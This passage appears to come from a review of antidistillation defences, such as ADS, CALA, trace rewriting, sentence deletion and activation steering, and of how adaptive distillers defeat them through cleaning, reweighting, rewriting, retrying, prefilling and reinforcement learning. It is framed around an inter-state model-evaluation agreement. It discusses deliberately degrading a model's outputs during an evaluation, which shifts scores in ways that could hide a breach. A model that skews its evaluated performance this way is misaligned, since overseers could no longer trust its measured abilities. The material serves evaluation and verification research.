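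Their method, Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters (CALA), leaves the original teacher untouched and trains a small extra module, the adapter. For each token, the adapter reads the teacher's final internal state, $h_t$, and computes a correction to the scores of all possible next tokens:

$$z_t^{(\delta)} = \tilde z_t + \delta\,A(h_t)$$

Here $\tilde z_t$ is the teacher's original list of scores and $A(h_t)$ is the correction. The defender can set $\delta$ anywhere from 0, which restores the original teacher, to 1, which applies the full correction. With DOGe, by contrast, changing the strength requires retraining the output layer.

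Dao and colleagues first take one temporary step that makes a proxy student worse at predicting the teacher's traces. They then train the adapter to move the teacher's probabilities towards those of this worsened proxy, giving most weight to tokens where the proxy is unsure. They consider only the proxy's 50 most likely tokens at each position, which keeps the adapter from promoting absurd words.

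Two further terms in the training loss limit the damage to the teacher. One penalises the adapter for drifting from the teacher's original probabilities. The other keeps it close to the prediction the teacher would make from one of its middle layers, which Dao and colleagues expect to favour fluent wording.

The adapter's two aims often conflict, because changes that preserve the teacher can undo changes that harm the student. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the loss that preserves the teacher and $g_a$ the gradient of the loss that harms the student. CALA combines them as

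$$g = g_u + c\,g_a \qquad\qquad c=\max\left(0,\ \kappa-\frac{\langle g_u,g_a\rangle}{\|g_a\|^2}\right)$$

with $\kappa = 0.5$. The fraction measures how much of $g_a$ the preserving gradient already contains. If it contains 0.6, then $c$ is zero and the adapter simply follows $g_u$. If $g_u$ pulls the other way, with a fraction of −0.3, then $c$ rises to 0.8. Dao and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change to $g_u$ that guarantees a fixed minimum of progress towards harming the student.

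At a teacher accuracy of about 79% to 80%, the student scored 47.7% under CALA and 50.8% under ADS. The 3-point gap is larger than the spread between runs (standard deviations of 1.7 and 0.4 points), but Dao and colleagues do not claim statistical significance from three runs. At CALA's strongest setting, the spread was 5.5 points, which casts doubt on their tests of which parts of the method matter. For example, removing the step that worsens the proxy raised the student's accuracy from 34.2% to 41.0%, but each figure comes from a single run, and the student averaged 39.2% when they repeated the full method.

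CALA's advantage over ADS also depended on the student, so A would need to know B's student to choose between them. With the teacher scoring about 79%, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 28.6% under CALA and 35.1% under ADS. The order was reversed for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 71.8% under CALA and 68.2% under ADS. At the strongest settings, it scored 67.7% under CALA and 54.3% under ADS.

### Rewriting a finished trace

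A defender can also let the teacher answer normally, then edit the text. Ma and colleagues have a second language model rewrite each trace. Their simplest instruction is to make the trace unhelpful for distillation but keep the correct final answer.

The researchers found a better instruction by automated search. A language model proposed instructions, and the researchers scored each one by using it to rewrite 100 GSM8K traces, training three proxy students on them, and measuring how far the students' accuracy fell. They gave the model the scores so it could propose more, over five rounds. The winning instruction was to write the reasoning in "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon", with no mention of distillation.

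This method had by far the largest effect in this section. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.7% after training on the original traces and 8.6% after training on the rewritten ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 74.9% to 13.6%, and on MATH it fell from 44.2% to 13.7%. The technical language can't be the whole cause, because when Ma and colleagues told the teacher to write in the same style from the start, the student's accuracy stayed within 3% of the normal result.

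The drop to 8.6% overstates the protection, much as the worst results for nasty teachers did. Dao and colleagues measured 43.5% for the same student without distillation, so training on rewritten traces made the student worse. A distiller who tested it would discard it, losing the cost of the attempt and the gain of about 14 points that ordinary traces would have brought.

The rewriter also corrected some of the teacher's mistakes, which raised accuracy from 88.8% to 91.6% on GSM8K and by about 22 points on MATH. A commercial provider might welcome this, but an evaluator would be measuring the combined ability of two models. The rewriter in these experiments had 120 billion parameters and the teacher only 7 billion. The next table shows the GSM8K results when Ma and colleagues changed the sizes.

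| Teacher | Rewriter | Teacher's accuracy, before and after | Student's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 120 billion | 88.8%, 91.6% | 57.7%, 8.6% |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 88.8%, 89.3% | 57.7%, 23.6% |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 88.8%, 88.1% | 57.7%, 30.2% |
| 120 billion | 120 billion | 93.5%, 93.3% | 54.5%, 19.9% |

When the rewriter was no larger than the teacher, the teacher's score hardly changed, and the student still did much worse than without distillation. These rows are the most relevant to an agreement between states, because A would probably submit its strongest model and have no stronger one to use as a rewriter. On this evidence, rewriting harms a passive distiller more than ADS does and changes the score less. But GSM8K is easy for a 120-billion-parameter model, so rewriting could correct or introduce few mistakes.

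Ma and colleagues used the same technique to mark traces. They told the rewriter to insert a meaningless equation, such as "x137 = 666", into 10% of them, and later asked the student to complete it. With five queries, they identified a Llama student with 8 billion parameters every time and raised no false alarms. The mark was harder to detect in Llama-3.2-3B, where they detected it 55% of the time with five queries and 99% of the time with 20.

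Another rewriting method, PART (2025), is designed to keep all the information in the trace. A fine-tuned language model removes the teacher's remarks to itself and puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. Ma and colleagues judge that PART preserves meaning better than ADS and DOGe but has a limited effect on students.

### Deleting the most influential sentences

ADS and DOGe can alter any token in a trace, and readers often notice the result. Hartman and colleagues' method, Thought Anchor Removal (TARS), instead deletes a few sentences and leaves the rest unchanged. It draws on research suggesting that a few sentences have an outsized influence on the rest of a trace.

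To find these sentences, the method examines the teacher's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some repeatedly focus on a few earlier sentences. The method selects the heads with the most concentrated attention and scores each sentence by how much attention it receives through them from later parts of the trace. It then deletes up to $k$ sentences, starting with expressions of doubt, then plans, then self-checks, and taking the highest-scoring sentences first within each group. It always keeps the problem statement and the final answer.

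Before testing the defence, Hartman and colleagues checked whether students pick up the same pattern of attention. They had the teacher and a Llama student rank the sentences in 128 MATH traces. The correlation between the rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 afterwards, so the student seems to pick up some of the pattern, although most of the agreement was there from the start.

Deleting more sentences from MATH traces lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma student. Deleting sentences at random did less harm. In one comparison, the Gemma student scored 11.9% after training on traces with ten sentences removed and 7.9% after training on ADS traces. ADS also reduced the share of traces with a correct answer from about 56% to 37%, while TARS left it unchanged. But TARS had no meaningful effect on a smaller Llama student on MATH, or on any of three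 students on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Hartman and colleagues suggest that the small Llama student was already too weak at competition mathematics to lose much accuracy.

They describe the deletions as hard to detect, but their measurements are mixed. Removing five sentences from MATH traces changed the wording much less than the mildest ADS setting did (a distance from the originals of 0.025 against 0.230, where identical texts score zero). However, perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model, rose by 24% under TARS and by 2% under ADS. A distiller normally has no original to compare the wording with, but can calculate perplexity from the released text alone.

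Hartman and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the deletions can move the distribution of traces:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\le k\,m\log\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Here $k$ is the number of separate passages deleted, $m$ is the number of preceding tokens that the model's next choice depends on, and $\gamma$ is the smallest probability the model gives to any allowed token. The limit is too loose to reassure a defender. Even if $m$ were only 10 and $\gamma$ were 0.01, a single deletion could add 46 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit from 2 nats upward.

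TARS would suit an evaluation that grades only final answers, because it can't change them. It would be much less suitable for an audit, because an inspector checking whether A's model was really trying would look for its plans, doubts and checks, and TARS deletes those sentences first. The method also doesn't help when the answer itself is long, as a program can be, unless the defender is willing to delete part of it.

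### Changing the teacher's style

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that students gain much of their reasoning ability by copying the teacher's style. It tries to corrupt that style by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the teacher's activations as it writes.

They gave their teacher, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 200 problems and collected an ordinary answer and a styled answer to each. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gives a direction, $\hat v$, which they rescale to length one. At each token, the program changes the activations $a$ at a chosen layer to

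$$\tilde a = a+\alpha\,\|a\|\,\hat v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Multiplying by $\|a\|$, the size of the activations, keeps the push in proportion as they grow or shrink.

The program picks one of four styles at random for each request, so that a distiller can't just learn to remove one pattern. The "scratchpad" style reads like informal thinking aloud, "distractor" switches to an unrelated problem before coming back, "dead-end" begins with a wrong approach and then corrects it, and "jargon" uses dense technical language.

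On GSM8K, three students with between 3 and 8 billion parameters lost about 9% to 11% in accuracy, and a stronger one, Qwen3-8B, lost 6% to 7%. Individual styles could have a larger effect, with the distractor style lowering Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by up to 32%. The teacher also scored highest with that style. On MATH problems, two students lost 10% to 12%, but the dead-end style did the most harm there. On two multiple-choice tests, steering had little effect, perhaps because the listed options help a student find the answer.

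Ngo and Chattopadhyay intend the provider to steer only its answers to users whom a separate system has flagged as malicious. When they simulated a flagging system that missed some queries, the student did about as well as normal if half or fewer of its training examples came from steered answers, and was clearly harmed only at 75% and above. In a verification evaluation, B is the only user, so A would have to steer every answer it wanted to protect, including those that determine the score.

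### Results outside grade-school mathematics

Most of the clear results come from GSM8K. MATH is a poor test of protection for Llama-3.2-3B because the student learns so little from the traces. In Dao and colleagues' experiments, the student scored 9.7% without distillation and between 10.9% and 14.2% after training on outputs from any of the methods, so a defence could lower its score by only about 4 points. With ADS, the teacher scored between 58% and 60% at all four settings, and the student between 13% and 14%.

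They also trained students on MMLU traces and tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. At one matched level of teacher accuracy, the student scored 27.2% under CALA and 31.2% under ADS. At another, the scores were 23.3% and 23.1%. Guessing would give 25%, so these results provide very little evidence about either defence.

Trace rewriting did carry over to general knowledge. Ma and colleagues lowered students' MMLU-Pro scores to about 10%, near the level of guessing, but the rewriter also raised the teacher's score by as much as 34.7 points. An evaluator who relied on the raised score would greatly overestimate the teacher.

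Jiang's DistillGuard compares nine defence configurations and finds that removing the working from outputs did not stop a student model from learning to program. This is further reason not to generalise from results in mathematics. Cyberattack tasks are closer to programming than to school arithmetic, so defences that depend on spoiling the explanation might not stop a student from learning them.

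### Running costs

Dao and colleagues timed the undefended teacher, ADS and CALA on one Nvidia H100 GPU, in batches of 64 prompts.

| Method | Time per batch | Tokens per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended teacher | 25.8 s | 828.5 | 20.1 GB |
| ADS | 89.2 s | 465.1 | 39.3 GB |
| CALA | 31.5 s | 708.3 | 20.2 GB |

ADS took about 3.5 times as long as the undefended teacher, and CALA took 1.2 times as long. Running the proxy accounts for only part of the extra time. ADS took about 1.8 times as long per token, close to the doubling of computation that Savani and colleagues had estimated. Multiplying each time by its speed shows that ADS also produced almost twice as many tokens per batch. These longer responses add to the defender's computation.

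The other methods add computation at different stages. DOGe adds almost none to each answer but requires training in advance, and more training whenever the defender wants a different strength. Steering adds one small calculation at each chosen layer, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay rate its overhead as low. TARS needs one more pass of the teacher over each finished trace. This takes much less time than writing the trace did, because a language model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. Trace rewriting probably takes the most computation, since a second model has to rewrite every trace. In the main experiments, that model was 17 times the size of the teacher.

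These differences would matter much less in a verification evaluation than they do to a company that answers millions of queries a day. At the speeds in the table, a single processor would take about 34 minutes to complete 5,000 tasks without a defence and just under two hours with ADS. Agreeing on the additional software would be harder, because a proxy, adapter or rewriting model would have to run inside the enclave, and B would have to make sure it did nothing except hinder copying.

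### Conditions the experiments leave out

Nearly all the teachers had 7 or 12 billion parameters, and the students had between 1 and 8 billion. A state would be protecting a far larger model, probably against a much stronger student. The evidence on stronger students conflicts. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that their strongest student lost the least, while Ma and colleagues report that rewriting reduced accuracy more for more capable students. Some of the accuracy these students lost must be ability they had before the training, which a distiller could keep by not training on the traces.

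Savani and colleagues, Dao and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues trained only a small set of weights added to each student and left the original weights fixed. This takes less computing power than retraining the whole student. A state with more computing power could retrain the whole student and might find a stronger or weaker effect.

Most of the comparisons come from researchers proposing their own method, who had more reason to tune that method carefully than to tune ADS or DOGe. The original ADS results on MMLU differ greatly from the later reproduction, which shows how much can depend on such choices. Many of the figures also come from a single training run, and the repeated runs of CALA show that one run can be off by 5 points.

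The student models trained on one response to each prompt, and the researchers tested them as soon as that training ended. A developer building a useful model would normally inspect the data before training on it and train the model further afterwards.

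## Experiments with distillers who adapt

A distiller who finds nonsense in its training data can give the damaged text less weight, clean it, have another model rewrite it, query the teacher again, or train the student further after distillation. Five groups tested methods like these in 2026, most often against ADS.

### Specifying what the distiller may do

Libon and colleagues argue that judging whether a defence works requires first specifying what the distiller can do. They describe a distiller by its query budget, $Q$, the total number of times it may query the teacher; its data budget, $D$, the number of different prompts it has; and its interface profile, $P$, which describes what it can send and what it gets back.

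The two budgets are separate because good new prompts are expensive to write, while resending an old one costs only the price of the query. When $Q = D$, the distiller can query every prompt once, or skip some to retry others. When $Q > D$, it can query every prompt and still have retries left.

The interface profile has three parts. On the input side, a distiller may be able to set the temperature, hold a conversation over several turns, or supply the first words of the answer. The provider may then filter, shorten or summarise what the model wrote. On the output side, the distiller may receive only text, or token probabilities as well. The profile sets no limit on what the distiller does on its own computers, because the provider cannot restrict it.

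In the original tests of ADS, $Q$ and $D$ were equal, and the distiller saw only text and did no processing of its own. A commercial provider has to guess what a more capable distiller would do, but the agreement between states A and B would specify most of this. $D$ would be the number of test tasks, $Q$ that number multiplied by the attempts allowed per task, and $P$ what the enclave accepts and releases. It is even safer to assume free local computation when the distiller is a state than when it is a company.

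### Reweighting outputs already held

Allouah and colleagues let their distiller adapt only by choosing how much each trace counts in training. It sends no extra queries and doesn't change the text. At each training step, the distiller scores every trace in the current batch by how much training on it would lower the student's loss on a separate set of problems, then weights the trace by $e$ raised to half its score. In a batch of three traces with scores of 4, 2 and 0, the traces would get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. This weighting rule is the distiller's best response in their game.

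The distiller has an advantage here over an ADS defender, who computes the gradient once, on a proxy, before any training. The distiller can use its real student and update the scores as the student learns. It needs some problems of its own to compute the loss, but B would have those because it wrote the test.

The models were the same as in the original ADS experiments, and the figures are averages over three runs.

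| Test | Teacher's outputs | Teacher's accuracy | Student, passive | Student, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Unaltered | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| GSM8K | PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% |
| MATH | Unaltered | 62% | 15% | 15% |
| MATH | ADS | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| MATH | PoE | 60% | 9% | 13% |

Reweighting helps students trained on altered outputs because those outputs vary so much in quality. One low-scoring trace begins sensibly and then just repeats the word "raiding", and a student loses almost nothing by giving such traces little weight. Reweighting made no difference to students trained on unaltered outputs, so it is not simply a better way to train.

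On GSM8K, ADS lowered a passive student's score by 23 points and a reweighting student's by only 5. The teacher also lost 5 points, so if B reweighted, A would lower its own evaluation score by about as much as it hindered B. PoE did slightly better against reweighting, lowering the student's score by 7 points and the teacher's by 6. The MATH results point the same way but add little, because the students scored so low and the runs differed so much.

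The gap between passive and adaptive students also appeared when the defender used a smaller proxy. Reweighting raised the student from 40% to 52% with ADS retuned to keep the teacher at 82%, and from 45% to 53% with PoE. Allouah and colleagues describe these recoveries as a lower bound, since a distiller with more options could still choose to reweight.

### Cleaning and filtering

ADS often leaves long runs of repeated nonsense, because once a model has repeated something a few times, each repetition makes another more likely. In one trace, the teacher correctly works out how many minutes a man spends on his dog each day, then writes "xD" on line after line. Libon and colleagues removed such passages with a simple program that shortens any run of five or more identical characters to one, deletes consecutive duplicate lines, and collapses repeated phrases of up to six tokens.

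They tested this at five perturbation strengths, all mild enough for the teacher to keep at least 70% accuracy on GSM8K. Students trained on uncleaned traces at the higher strengths did worse than the same model without distillation. After cleaning, students beat that baseline at all five strengths. The distiller sent no extra queries and did not need to know how the defence worked.

More careful cleaning helped further. Libon and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, an outside model, to mark the noisy tokens in each trace, and then deleted them. Because the outside model only chose what to delete, it could not add knowledge of its own. Before cleaning, the student's accuracy had fallen about twice as far as the teacher's. With this method and the repetition program together, both accuracies fell by roughly the same amount. The student model could also clean the traces itself. Given two examples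 of noisy traces and their cleaned versions, it rewrote the rest with similar results as long as the perturbation was mild.

Distillers gained little from discarding traces with wrong answers or from inserting remarks such as "hmm" and "wait", which some defences remove. Allouah and colleagues discarded every trace that contained an unexpected script or a token repeated more than eight times in a row. This raised a passive student's accuracy by 2.6 points under ADS and 5.5 under PoE, but training on reweighted, unfiltered traces raised it by a further 16 and 13 points. One reason may be that a trace with a ruined passage often still contains a good solution, which is lost if the whole trace is discarded but kept if only the passage is deleted.

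A defence that produces cleaner text should be harder to filter. Dao and colleagues tested this on ADS and on their own method, CALA, which keeps to fairly likely words. Their distiller discarded the fifth of traces with the highest perplexity under the untrained student model.

| Teacher's accuracy (approx.) | CALA student, unfiltered | CALA student, filtered | ADS student, unfiltered | ADS student, filtered |
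|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55.5% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| 84% | 50.8% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| 79% | 47.3% | 51.8% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| 65% | 34.2% | 44.6% | 38.6% | 41.3% |

Filtering hardly changed the results for ADS, except at the strongest setting. It weakened CALA more as the perturbation grew, and eliminated CALA's lead at the two stronger settings. These are single runs. The 34.2% figure looks unusually low, because the same setting averaged 39.2% over three runs, so part of the 10-point recovery may be chance. The recovery was also incomplete. The same student scored 43.5% with no distillation, so it learned almost nothing from the filtered traces at the strongest setting.

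Libon and colleagues used perplexity to delete surprising tokens instead of whole traces. When they added this to the repetition program, the student did worse than with the program alone, perhaps because some of the surprising tokens were part of the reasoning.

### Rewriting by another model

Deleting text does not help much when the whole trace is written in a style that students learn badly from, as in Ngo and Chattopadhyay's steering defence. They tested two ways of removing the style. One was DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that swaps words and reorders sentences within a paragraph, but students trained on its output did about as badly as before.

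The second rewriter was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model. Ngo and Chattopadhyay told it to keep every fact, every calculation and the final answer, to cut anything irrelevant, and to write plainly in the original order. They did not tell it which styles the defence used. Students learned well from the rewritten traces. Even traces in the most disruptive styles became good training data, because the steered teacher had written at length and the rewriter kept the useful detail. Ngo and Chattopadhyay accept that anyone willing to pay for a capable rewriter can largely undo their defence.

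The rewriter had 14 billion parameters and the teacher had 12 billion. A model of that size can solve most grade-school problems unaided, so some of what the students learned may have come from the rewriter, even though it was told not to recompute anything. A distiller who already had a model as good as the teacher would have little reason to copy the teacher.

An easier approach is to ask the teacher to drop the style. Ngo and Chattopadhyay wrote a system prompt that forbade technical jargon and demanded plain everyday English. It worked when the defender had used a prompt to produce the jargon, but not when the defender had steered the model's activations. In their example, however, the steered model uses the phrases "refractive interactional entropy" and "pecuniary remittance" in its response to a simple problem about the money needed to buy a wallet. It is hard to see how an evaluator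 could use such a transcript.

### Asking again

A distiller with spare queries can retry the prompts that got wrong answers. Libon and colleagues let their distiller repeat a prompt up to twice if the answer was incorrect, and cleaned all the traces with the repetition program. The distiller has to know the right answers to decide which prompts to retry. Many distillers would not know them, but B would have the answer key to its own test.

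Retrying made almost no difference when the budget was fixed at an average of one query per prompt, because each retry meant skipping another prompt. When Libon and colleagues raised the budget to 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times the number of prompts, the student improved with each increase. At the three lowest strengths, twice as many queries as prompts brought the student almost back to the accuracy it reached with ordinary sampling.

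Libon and colleagues propose a matched-utility budget for the number of queries a fair test should allow a distiller. If a perturbation makes the teacher wrong more often, honest users who need a right answer have to retry more often, and the provider cannot object when a distiller does the same. The budget is therefore $D$ multiplied by the average number of queries an honest user would need per prompt.

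Suppose the perturbed teacher always solves half the prompts and solves each of the others in 40% of attempts, so its accuracy is 70%. A user needs one query for each easy prompt and on average 2.5 for each hard one, so the matched-utility budget is $1.75D$. A stronger perturbation causes more errors, so this budget allows the distiller more retries. Libon and colleagues estimated that, at the higher strengths in the range, it brought the student's accuracy nearly back to its level with ordinary sampling. They based this estimate on the budgets they had tested and did not measure it directly. They also left out prompts that the teacher failed 16 times in a row, so the true budget would be larger.

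Retrying fails for many prompts when the perturbation is very strong. At $\lambda = 0.182$, well outside the range that keeps the teacher useful, 16 attempts produced a correct answer for only 67% of prompts.

Unlike an ordinary user, an evaluator wants to know how often the model succeeds and doesn't need a right answer to each task. But it often has good reason to sample many answers. If B wants to detect a skill that appears in 2% of attempts, it might ask for 50 answers per task, a query budget of $50D$. Libon and colleagues found that ADS had lost most of its effect at $4D$ or less.

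### Choosing the first word

Some providers allow prefilling, in which a user writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. DeepSeek offers it, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Libon and colleagues started every answer with the word "First". The student gained about 5 more points at every query budget, and with the larger budgets it came close to full recovery at all five perturbation strengths. A count of the changed tokens confirmed that ADS changes the teacher's top choice most often where the teacher's confidence is low. A sensible first word raised the teacher's confidence in the tokens that followed, so ADS changed fewer tokens and more of the traces were correct.

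B could have an innocent reason to want to choose the opening words of the answers, such as making them all follow one format. An agreement that allowed A to use ADS would have to settle whether B may do this, because both sides might otherwise overlook that it is a security question.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

After distillation, Javaheri and colleagues also trained their student models by reinforcement learning, as they expect a serious developer would.

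The first experiment tested whether distillation and reinforcement learning work better together. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 19.8% on three mathematics tests after distillation alone, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone, and 30.5% after both. Distillation seems to increase the number of problems a model can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably. For Qwen models, distilling before reinforcement learning added at most about 1 point.

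They then trained students on ADS traces at several perturbation strengths, and afterwards with reinforcement learning. Low, mild and high perturbation cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The main experiment used a Qwen student with only 0.5 billion parameters, and an appendix repeats part of it with the Llama model. The table gives the average score on the three tests.

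| Student's training data | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered traces | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| ADS, low | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| ADS, mild | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| ADS, high | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

With Qwen, the damage from low and mild perturbation disappeared. Only high perturbation did lasting damage, and at that strength the teacher itself was useless. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a distiller who uses reinforcement learning would benefit about as much from ADS traces as from ordinary ones.

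This student, however, gained almost nothing from ordinary traces. It averaged 40.6% with them and 40.3% with no distillation, so ADS had little to protect. The best evidence for their conclusion comes from Minerva, the harder of the tests they highlight. Students trained on unaltered traces, or on traces with low or mild alteration, all finished at about 39% on it, compared with 37% for reinforcement learning alone.

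The Llama results support the opposite conclusion. Unaltered traces gave a lasting gain of 3.6 points, while students trained on altered traces ended up 2 to 3 points worse than with no distillation. The gap between unaltered and low-perturbation traces widened during reinforcement learning, from 1.4 points to 5.6. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the altered traces simply came from a worse teacher, but accept that ADS can sometimes be effective. They also warn that Qwen models can improve under reinforcement learning for spurious reasons, and they prefer Llama for their other main experiment. The Llama result therefore deserves at least as much weight as the Qwen one, and the claim that reinforcement learning breaks ADS is not yet well established.

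Even so, the cost to A would be high. A 10% relative loss would turn a score of 72% into about 65%.

### Learning from summaries

Several providers show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. To test how much this protects against distillation, Javaheri and colleagues used an open teacher whose full traces were available for comparison. One model summarised the traces, and a weak 3-billion-parameter model expanded each summary into a full worked solution. They trained the Llama student on these solutions, then used reinforcement learning.

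On Minerva, a set of hard problems, the student scored 22.5% with the expanded summaries, 23.6% with the original traces and 17.3% with no distillation. On MATH500, which is also hard, the scores were 21.0%, 19.4% and 14.8% respectively. The student trained on expanded summaries did worse on GSM8K, at 36.7% against 48.7%, but a second round of both kinds of training closed that gap.

Two controls help explain the result. When the weak model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, the student gained nothing lasting on the hard problems, so the useful information must have come from the teacher. When the student trained on the unaltered summaries, it gained almost nothing after reinforcement learning. Distilling from the summaries therefore worked only once another model had filled in the steps.

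Allouah and colleagues trained the same Llama model on reasoning summaries from three commercial models. It reached 52% to 55% on GSM8K, compared with 3% after training on questions and answers alone. Much of that gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form, since Dao and colleagues measured 43.5% for this model with no distillation. On MATH, the model scored 11% after training on questions and answers alone and 12% to 16% after training on the summaries.

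### The dual-use argument

Javaheri and colleagues think these results reflect a problem with any defence that works on one response at a time. Suppose a researcher asks a model how to prove a theorem, and a distiller asks the same question to train a student. If the response contains the steps of the proof, a second model can restate them as a clean solution for the student to learn from. The student doesn't have to learn the method perfectly, because reinforcement learning can make the student reliable later. If the defender leaves steps out, both the distiller and the researcher have to work harder.

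The argument depends on a model being able to restate the altered traces. ADS and steering try to produce traces that make sense to a reader but are poor training examples. The distiller gets around this by having a model read the traces and restate them. Qwen2.5-14B was good enough to do this, but DIPPER was not. As more capable models become widely available, more distillers will have one that is good enough.

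Ma and colleagues' trace rewriting severely harmed student models while the teacher's measured accuracy rose. This looked like a counterexample to the dual-use argument, but the defence seems to have worked largely by withholding the explanation, as one would expect from that argument. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten training traces that Ma and colleagues had published and found that the median length had dropped from 240 words to 2, with 72% of the rewrites at five words or fewer. A distiller could not restore the missing reasoning, and a human reader could not follow it either.

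The argument is weaker as a forecast of what a distiller will achieve. In the Llama experiment, the teacher that produced the mildly altered traces had kept 70% of its accuracy, so the traces contained many correct solutions. Yet the student did better without training on them. The distiller had not cleaned, reweighted or rewritten the traces. They probably contained the information, but training on the raw text did not extract it.

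It also covers only text that shows how to do something, not a bare score. It doesn't rule out defences that work across many responses, such as the linked random seeds that Diao and colleagues propose. Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in spotting suspicious groups of queries. Neither approach would help A, which already knows who is asking.

### Raising the distiller's costs

Defenders can reply that they never promised to make copying impossible. Ngo and Chattopadhyay present steering as a cheap deterrent that makes copying more expensive. They also want a distiller to spend money collecting bad data and find out it is bad only after training on it.

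Adapting seems to take distillers little extra effort or money in the attacks tested here. An ordinary computer program can delete repetitions. Reweighting requires extra gradient calculations but no queries. Doubling the queries for the GSM8K experiments means 5,231 more answers, which would cost about $26 at 500 tokens each and $10 per million tokens. Reinforcement learning is expensive, but a developer who wanted a strong model would do it anyway. By contrast, ADS made the teacher take almost three times as long to generate its answers in Allouah and colleagues' tests, and this slowdown affects every answer the defender protects.

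Steering compares better, since it costs the defender almost nothing and forces the distiller to run a capable model over every trace. That expense might be enough to hinder a small company copying a model on a tight budget, but a state would hardly notice it. The trap would not work on a state either, because B would have to approve the software in the enclave and would know from the start that A was altering the outputs.

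The number of queries B needs matters more if B is short of queries rather than money. An agreement could allow one answer per task and forbid B from choosing the opening words, which would rule out retrying and prefilling. B could still use any method that runs on its own computers. In the GSM8K tests, reweighting alone left ADS with about 5 points of protection and PoE with about 7. B could also clean or rewrite the traces first, and none of the five groups measured how much protection would remain after a distiller had combined all of these methods.

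### Small models and familiar mathematics

The teachers in these experiments had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, apart from the commercial models that supplied summaries, and the students had between 0.5 and 8 billion. The attacks were tested on mathematics, much of it at grade-school level. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the resources to run reinforcement learning on anything larger than 3 billion parameters. ADS is also the only defence that more than one group attacked, so these experiments do not show that adaptive distillers defeat output perturbation in general.

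A state would have larger and better models for cleaning and rewriting, more computing power for reinforcement learning, and staff who could study the altered text and design an attack for it. But these experiments may have made the distiller's job too easy, because GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B are good at grade-school mathematics and can detect a step that doesn't belong. B would want to copy skills that its own models lack. If A's model wrote an unfamiliar cyberattack and the perturbation changed one crucial command, B's model might miss the error or wrongly change a correct step.

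Some evidence suggests that the model that cleans the traces need not be as skilled as the teacher. Libon and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter student cleaned traces from a teacher more than twice its size, and the weak model that expanded Javaheri and colleagues' summaries could not have taught the student anything lasting by itself. However, both experiments used problems for which B's equivalent would know the right answer. B could check a cyberattack by running it, but could not check an open-ended plan that way.

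The defences in these tests were not the strongest possible either. ADS, CALA and steering were designed when their developers were thinking mainly of a passive distiller, and none of the five groups built the defence against an adaptive distiller that follows from Allouah and colleagues' full game.

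## Measured damage to scores and transcripts

Researchers who test these defences report the teacher's accuracy to show that its outputs remain useful to customers. These figures also measure bias, because if state A ran the defence during an evaluation, state B would face a score shift equal to the defended teacher's accuracy minus the undefended teacher's.

### Score shifts at settings the developers consider usable

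For their main comparison, Allouah and colleagues chose settings that left the teacher's accuracy at a level they considered reasonable. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Test | Defence | Clean score | Perturbed score | Score shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | ADS | 87.2% | 82.1% | −5.1 |
| GSM8K | PoE | 87.2% | 81.6% | −5.6 |
| MATH | ADS | 61.8% | 61.2% | −0.6 |
| MATH | PoE | 61.8% | 60.1% | −1.7 |

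Each score has a standard error of half a point or less, so the GSM8K shifts are far too large to be due to chance, but the −0.6 shift on MATH could easily be.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a teacher can lose and remain usable. Savani and colleagues suggest that a loss of up to 5 points is probably the most practical range. Libon and colleagues count ADS as "high-utility" if the teacher still scores at least 70% on GSM8K, which allows a loss of about 20%. Some customers might accept a model that makes slightly more mistakes, but B would use the score to decide whether A had broken an agreement, and a loss of 5 points could hide a breach.

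### The shift depends on the test

Dao and colleagues ran ADS on one teacher at four strengths and on three tests. The shifts, shown in brackets, differed widely, so B cannot measure the shift once and add it back everywhere.

| ADS setting | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 59.2% | 70.0% |
| Weakest | 89.7% (−0.3) | 58.2% (−1.0) | 69.5% (−0.5) |
| Second | 84.0% (−6.0) | 57.9% (−1.3) | 68.0% (−2.0) |
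| Third | 78.9% (−11.1) | 58.8% (−0.4) | 65.4% (−4.6) |
| Strongest | 64.8% (−25.2) | 59.9% (+0.7) | 62.3% (−7.7) |

The strongest setting used a sampling temperature of 1.0, and the others used 0.9. This difference probably matters little, since raising the undefended teacher's temperature from 0.9 to 1.16 changed its scores by less than 2 points.

If B measured the shift on GSM8K at the third setting and used it to correct the MATH score, the result would be 69.9%, almost 11 points above the true score.

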